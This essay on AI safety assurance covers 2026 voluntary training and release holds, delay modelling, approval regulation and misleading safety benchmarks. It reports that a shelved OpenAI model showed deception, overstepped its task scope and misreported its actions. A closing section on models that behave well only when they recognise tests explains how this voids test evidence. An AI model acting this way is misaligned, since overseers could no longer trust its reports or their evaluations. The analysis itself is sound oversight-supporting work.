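In 2026 AI companies began to hold back their own models for lack of evidence that they were safe enough. Some of these holds stopped a release, and others stopped training:

| When | What the company held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | A security incident and a model with possibly critical hacking skills | Two weeks |
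| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | For good |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic: training of its next model | Security and alignment below the standard it wanted | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse not good enough | Until they improve |

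OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after internal safety tests. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to Kanchwala (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026), it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

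Discarding a finished model that it considered state of the art in several fields was a real loss to OpenAI, and no law required it. But a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model. OpenAI also had a method for judging whether the discarded model stayed within its task, and the tests showed that the model did this badly.

Nobody yet has a method for answering the broader question of whether a model is safe to train at all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable. It also says the cases probably cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.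 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and a review at each step from research to internal use to public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If that doubt is justified, OpenAI's reviewers face the same problem as a certifier asked to approve a level B neural network. The certifier would refuse, but OpenAI's reviewers have to weigh an incomplete argument while competitors carry on.

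### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's measures in an essay on 30 November. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic moved it from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

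Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

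Both can be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up in a close race, while Lifland is estimating when anyone reaches a dangerous level. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods and can use what they find when training starts, and other companies don't stop at all.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days in law. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones:

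| Waiting period for every new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The effect is larger than that of the training delay because the wait recurs with each model, but it is smaller than adding up the waits suggests. Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of models away. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

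The estimates in the table come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent support. The model also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and nobody has yet been able to check how well it predicts that speedup. The most reliable finding is probably the comparative one, that delaying a single training run does little when the research around it continues.

### A hold is not a gate

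Anthropic and OpenAI chose their holds and can end them without anyone's permission, so each company has to keep deciding whether waiting is still worthwhile. A legal requirement such as aircraft certification instead blocks a product for as long as the required evidence is missing.

OpenAI also writes the standard, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, and it began to rewrite the framework that month. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. A company may well tighten its rules at such a moment, but outsiders have good reason to trust a standard more when the applicant cannot change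 it. Avidyne, for example, could not have revised DO-178C while the FAA was examining PilotEye.

The US government's handling of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, falls between a hold and a gate. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release the model in stages because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). An earlier executive order had asked companies to submit new models for review voluntarily. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In practice OpenAI had to wait for permission, although no statute required it to. Because there was no published standard, other companies could not tell what evidence would have been enough.

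Voluntary holds can limit capabilities directly, as when Anthropic and OpenAI stopped training runs. This is an advantage over the approval requirements in aviation and medicine, which apply when a company wants to sell or operate something. A law could also limit capabilities directly, and Amodei wants one that lets the government block dangerous training as well as releases.

The largest difference between a legal gate and one company's hold is that the gate also binds competitors. If a company stops when its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival reaches the same point three months later, and holding for longer only changes who gets there first. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A gate that bound every American company could therefore cause a longer delay than a hold by one of them, but the delay would still be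 limited. It might be somewhat longer than the American lead if Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down too.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described the same constraint in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

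## Should safety advocates remove the bottleneck or keep it?

Slowing AI down everywhere would take an agreement that nobody has reached, but a lack of assurance already slows some uses. Safety advocates disagree about what to do with this bottleneck. Some want researchers to solve the assurance problem quickly, so that safe systems reach the people they would help. Others worry that safety research mostly helps companies sell AI sooner, or want to make developers prove safety before release. Still others think the bottleneck does little good, because companies and users bypass assurance requirements or meet them with poor evidence.

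### What waiting costs

The best-known estimate of the harm done by waiting concerns driverless cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model of American road deaths under different rules for when the cars can be sold. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures examined. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. In the second, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect and buyers adopt them faster. By 2070, the cars have saved 1.1 million lives in the first future and 580,000 in the second.

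In any year, the number of lives saved is roughly

$$D \times s \times r$$

where $D$ is the number of deaths expected without the cars, $s$ is their share of all miles driven, and $r$ is how much safer they are. The table includes a rough version of the calculation, with $D$ fixed at 37,000 (about the American total for 2016) and straight-line growth in the other two. RAND's totals are higher, probably because Americans drive more each year in its futures, but the ratio between the two policies is almost the same. The last two rows are additions.

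| Cars go on sale | How much safer | Years to reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070, rough version | RAND's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% at first, 90% from 2035 | 40 | 780,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2040 | 90% | 30 | 400,000 | 580,000 |
| 2025 | 90% | 30 | 800,000 | |
| 2025 | 90% | 40 | 670,000 | |

Only about 7 per cent of the early policy's benefit comes before 2035, while the cars are still mediocre and uncommon. The policy saves more lives because people start buying the cars 20 years sooner. If a strict rule delayed sales by only five years, between zero and 110,000 more people would die, depending on how fast people then bought the cars.

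Whether to keep the bottleneck depends largely on how long cars would take to become nearly perfect without mass sales. Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn from the miles they drive, so keeping them off the market slows their improvement. Waymo's injury record is some evidence against this, since the company achieved it with a taxi fleet, without selling cars to the public. But Waymo still needed to drive on public roads, which favours limited pilots over both policies in the model.

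Across all 500 futures, early introduction saved more lives in the long run every time, and in the short run most of the time. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the range as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because of the risk of a public backlash. (RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and says that this did not influence the work.)

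Nobody could have applied the permissive rule because, as RAND acknowledges, there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. Showing that a car causes 10 per cent fewer deaths takes about 22 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. RAND's estimate of lives lost is therefore a better argument for developing assurance methods than for doing without them. American rules are also hard to blame for the deaths in the model, since no company had such a car to sell in 2020.

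The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes a commercial case for solving assurance, arguing that independent checks build confidence in AI and so increase its use. Ministers hope the British market for such checks will grow from £1 billion to almost £19 billion in ten years, according to MLex's *UK publishes third-party AI assurance policy, roadmap* (2025). That would require growth of about 34 per cent a year. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors already ask for assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. techUK is a trade association with a leading part in the scheme, so it has reason to be optimistic.

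High sales of assessments would not show that the checks are good. If a developer pays the assessor and can switch to another, lenient assessors will tend to win customers. Aviation limits this problem because an authority that the applicant cannot replace decides whether the evidence is enough.

### Does safety research speed AI up?

Some safety researchers object that work meant to make AI safer also makes it more useful, and so brings dangerous systems closer. The best-documented argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoped it would be a first step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

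Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He guessed that his own part in it, together with his early work on language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that other people would have developed the method eventually, and that researchers have to fix basic problems before they can study harder ones. He also thought that keeping AI awkward to use would only delay progress and make it more abrupt, because people would underestimate the models for longer and then rush to catch up.

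A critic in the comments credited the method with most of ChatGPT's success, and valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money was 2 to 5 per cent of it. The person replying estimated that a lasting increase of this size would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as average investment, which would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks.

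They disagreed mainly about why people liked ChatGPT. If the reason was its training, the safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling AI, but if it was the free chat window and a better underlying model, the researchers had changed little. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly and had apparently not had this training, though that account of its training was a guess. All the figures in the exchange are also guesses, and nobody quantified how much the work had helped later safety research.

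In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose a way to tell helpful safety work from unhelpful safety work. Suppose a model detects 60 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and answers 70 per cent of ordinary questions correctly (invented figures). One research team raises the detection rate to 80 per cent without changing how well the model answers questions. Another team also reaches 80 per cent, but by building a smarter model that answers 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Both teams can report the same safety gain, but the second has also made the model more capable, which could do good or harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a *capabilities externality* and want researchers to measure it. They give training on users' preferences as an example, since users prefer smarter models.

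Assurance research is less exposed to this objection because it measures a system and need not improve it. Its effect on deployment depends on whether companies need permission. Take again the invented method that passes 45 of 50 safe systems and 5 of 50 unsafe ones:

| | Released before the method exists | Released afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies need approval | None | 45 safe, 5 unsafe | 45 more safe, 5 more unsafe |
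| Companies need no approval but act on the results | 50 safe, 50 unsafe | 45 safe, 5 unsafe | 5 fewer safe, 45 fewer unsafe |

In avionics, a new method would speed deployment, but it would do net harm if an unsafe system did more than nine times as much damage as a safe one did good. General-purpose models are closer to the second row, where no assurance requirement holds back deployment, so a new method cannot speed it up. The weak point there is that companies may not act on the results. Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention the worry that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to deploy earlier. In 2022 they considered this a future problem, because many companies then had no credible safety effort to be falsely confident about.

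### Making developers prove it

In the United States, a company can generally release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Supporters of *affirmative safety* want to require the developer to show beforehand, in a safety case, that the risk is acceptably low. The developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing great harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make it once models become capable enough. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about hacking once Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

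Approval regulation goes further by letting a regulator refuse a product. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. The FDA and FAA are its models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, have suggested licences for deploying frontier models widely. They cite a 2022 American poll in which 52 per cent of people supported advance approval for certain AI systems.

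An approval requirement can produce knowledge as well as delay. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes this argument from Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Medical AI fits the argument well. The maker of IDx-DR, which had no predicate (an earlier device to which it could claim equivalence), ran a prospective trial, while most makers of devices with a predicate did not.

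Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why the combination of testing and refusal works. The regulator asks for more evidence than the firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more. A firm with further products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's trust. But they find that the comparison between drugs and frontier AI fails in several places:

- A drug is the same molecule in every packet. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and the result may carry risks that the approved version did not.
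- A failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model. A regulator might therefore have to control training as well as sales.
- Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can measure how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. Banks' stress tests before 2008 had a similar gap, because they did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.
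- Regulators have to see what firms are doing. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing like that scrutiny.

Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell also expect strict rules to push some laboratories towards laxer countries, though they note that European drug regulators, who once asked for less than the FDA, moved towards the American standard. They do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. The FDA's powers grew over decades, from removing bad drugs after sale in 1906, to reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, to requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. They acknowledge that learning this gradually has a drawback if the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe.

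Opponents of keeping the bottleneck object to the delays it causes. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model holds up all its uses at once, from reading scans to finding security flaws, and that big companies can afford to wait while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. The first point is true but easy to overstate, because people still have the previous model during the delay and lose only the improvement the new one would bring. The second has support from medical devices, where Stern found that small firms were less likely to be first with a new type of product.

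### Refusals without a licensing law

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a US executive order of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models.

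Ten days later, according to the German broadcaster DW, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order was an export control that also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company shut off access for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials feared that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. They lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test future models before release.

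The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval, calls the outcome "a licensing system in disguise". It considers this worse in some ways than a formal system because the government published no standard and offered no appeal. This objection supports a proper gate as much as it supports having none, and Cato itself wants Congress to write clear limits into law. The episode also lacked the main benefit Kapczynski sees in a gate. Anthropic had a strong reason to satisfy the officials, but the case didn't show other developers what evidence to collect.

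### When a better score does not mean a safer model

A company that must show evidence of safety has a reason to choose evidence that makes it look good. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with language models. The researchers combined a dozen ordinary tests, of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked whether a safety test ranked the models in the same order as the ability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

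| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise models that know more than they do | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday right and wrong | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
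| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at about 82 per cent. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on the first three tests, and announce an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, whether or not anyone intends it.

The Brier score is a common and reasonable measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it can mislead because it also rewards accuracy itself. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting each answer as simply right or wrong, so lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 95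 per cent of the time and always claims to be certain is overconfident, but its score is 0.05. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 20 per cent between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests may do better. A high correlation is also not always a bad sign. The runway camera becomes safer as it gets better at finding trucks, and nobody can turn that skill against the passengers. But a general-purpose model that gets better at chemistry may give a student safer advice and also give a poisoner more effective help. Accuracy is therefore good evidence of safety for many narrow systems but poor evidence for general-purpose ones.

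Safetywashing doesn't show that gates are useless, but it is a reason to choose the evidence they require carefully. Medicine has long had the same problem. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA approves most new drugs on stand-in measures such as tumour growth, and mammography software passed its tests without helping radiologists find more cancers. A regulator can insist on a better measure, but it can do less when people switch to a product outside its authority, such as a general chatbot that will discuss insulin doses.

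### What made the gates hold

Approval requirements worked best in the four industries where the regulator knew what the system was for and could see the harm it did. The maker also had to answer for failures, someone independent investigated them, and the regulator could say no. General-purpose models meet few of these conditions:

| Condition | Example from the four industries | General-purpose models |
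|---|---|---|
| A defined use | IDx-DR looks for one disease | Absent, though a product built on the model may have one |
| A measurable harm | Crashes, missed disease | Present for wrong answers in a known field, absent for rare catastrophes |
| A liable maker | IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract | Unclear, especially once a customer has modified the model |
| Incident investigation | The NTSB's reports on Uber and Ford | Mostly left to the companies |
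| A regulator able to refuse | The FAA, the FDA and California's DMV | In the United States, only by improvised means |

Approval requirements in these industries became less effective when a condition they depended on was missing. Makers of fitness bands avoided medical review by changing the stated use of their products. California's DMV could not properly judge the Cruise collision until it had seen the whole video.

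Regulators can restore a defined use of AI by examining the product instead of the model, as the FDA did with UpDoc. This should work for an insulin app or a landing aid, but some dangers come with the model itself. A review of intended uses would not cover hacking into a power station, because no company would list that as one. The White House order tries to address this by having officials set a classified threshold for hacking ability, which is easier to test than how much harm will follow.

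Liability is hard to assign because several companies may share control of an AI system. If a hospital's supplier retrains another firm's model and the model then gives dangerous advice, either firm could have caused the fault. The supplier may also lack the information about the original model needed for proper testing.

A gate could itself create some of the missing conditions. Drug companies are easy to supervise partly because the law made them register their products and keep records. Training a frontier model also takes a very large data centre, which a regulator could find and monitor, at least while training stays expensive.

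### Tests that a model can recognise

A warning horn works the same way on a test bench as in an aircraft if the conditions match, so bench tests are a fair guide to its behaviour in flight. An AI model, however, may be able to distinguish tests from real use. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. The model would not need to plan this, because training sessions resemble tests and it may learn to behave well in situations of that kind.

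Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate $p$. If it recognises a share $q$ of the tests, they will show misbehaviour at a rate of only $(1-q)p$. After $n$ tests without a failure, the usual rule gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

For 3,000 clean tests, the limit on misbehaviour in use is:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest rate the tests leave open |
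|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100% |

In the last row, the tests have provided no evidence. More testing does not help much, because testers seldom know $q$, and no number of tests is enough if $q$ is 100 per cent. Failures are still informative. When GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its task in OpenAI's tests, that was good evidence against the model, and stronger than the evidence a clean result would have given in its favour.

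Car emissions tests have had the same problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly test models on copies of real work, which leaves fewer signs of a test, and monitor them after release. They can also examine a model's internal workings, although it is uncertain how much these methods reveal about large models. But copies of real work contain very few chances for a model to do serious damage, such as an opportunity to switch off a monitoring system. Testers have to stage those opportunities, and a staged opportunity is probably the easiest kind of test for a model to recognise.
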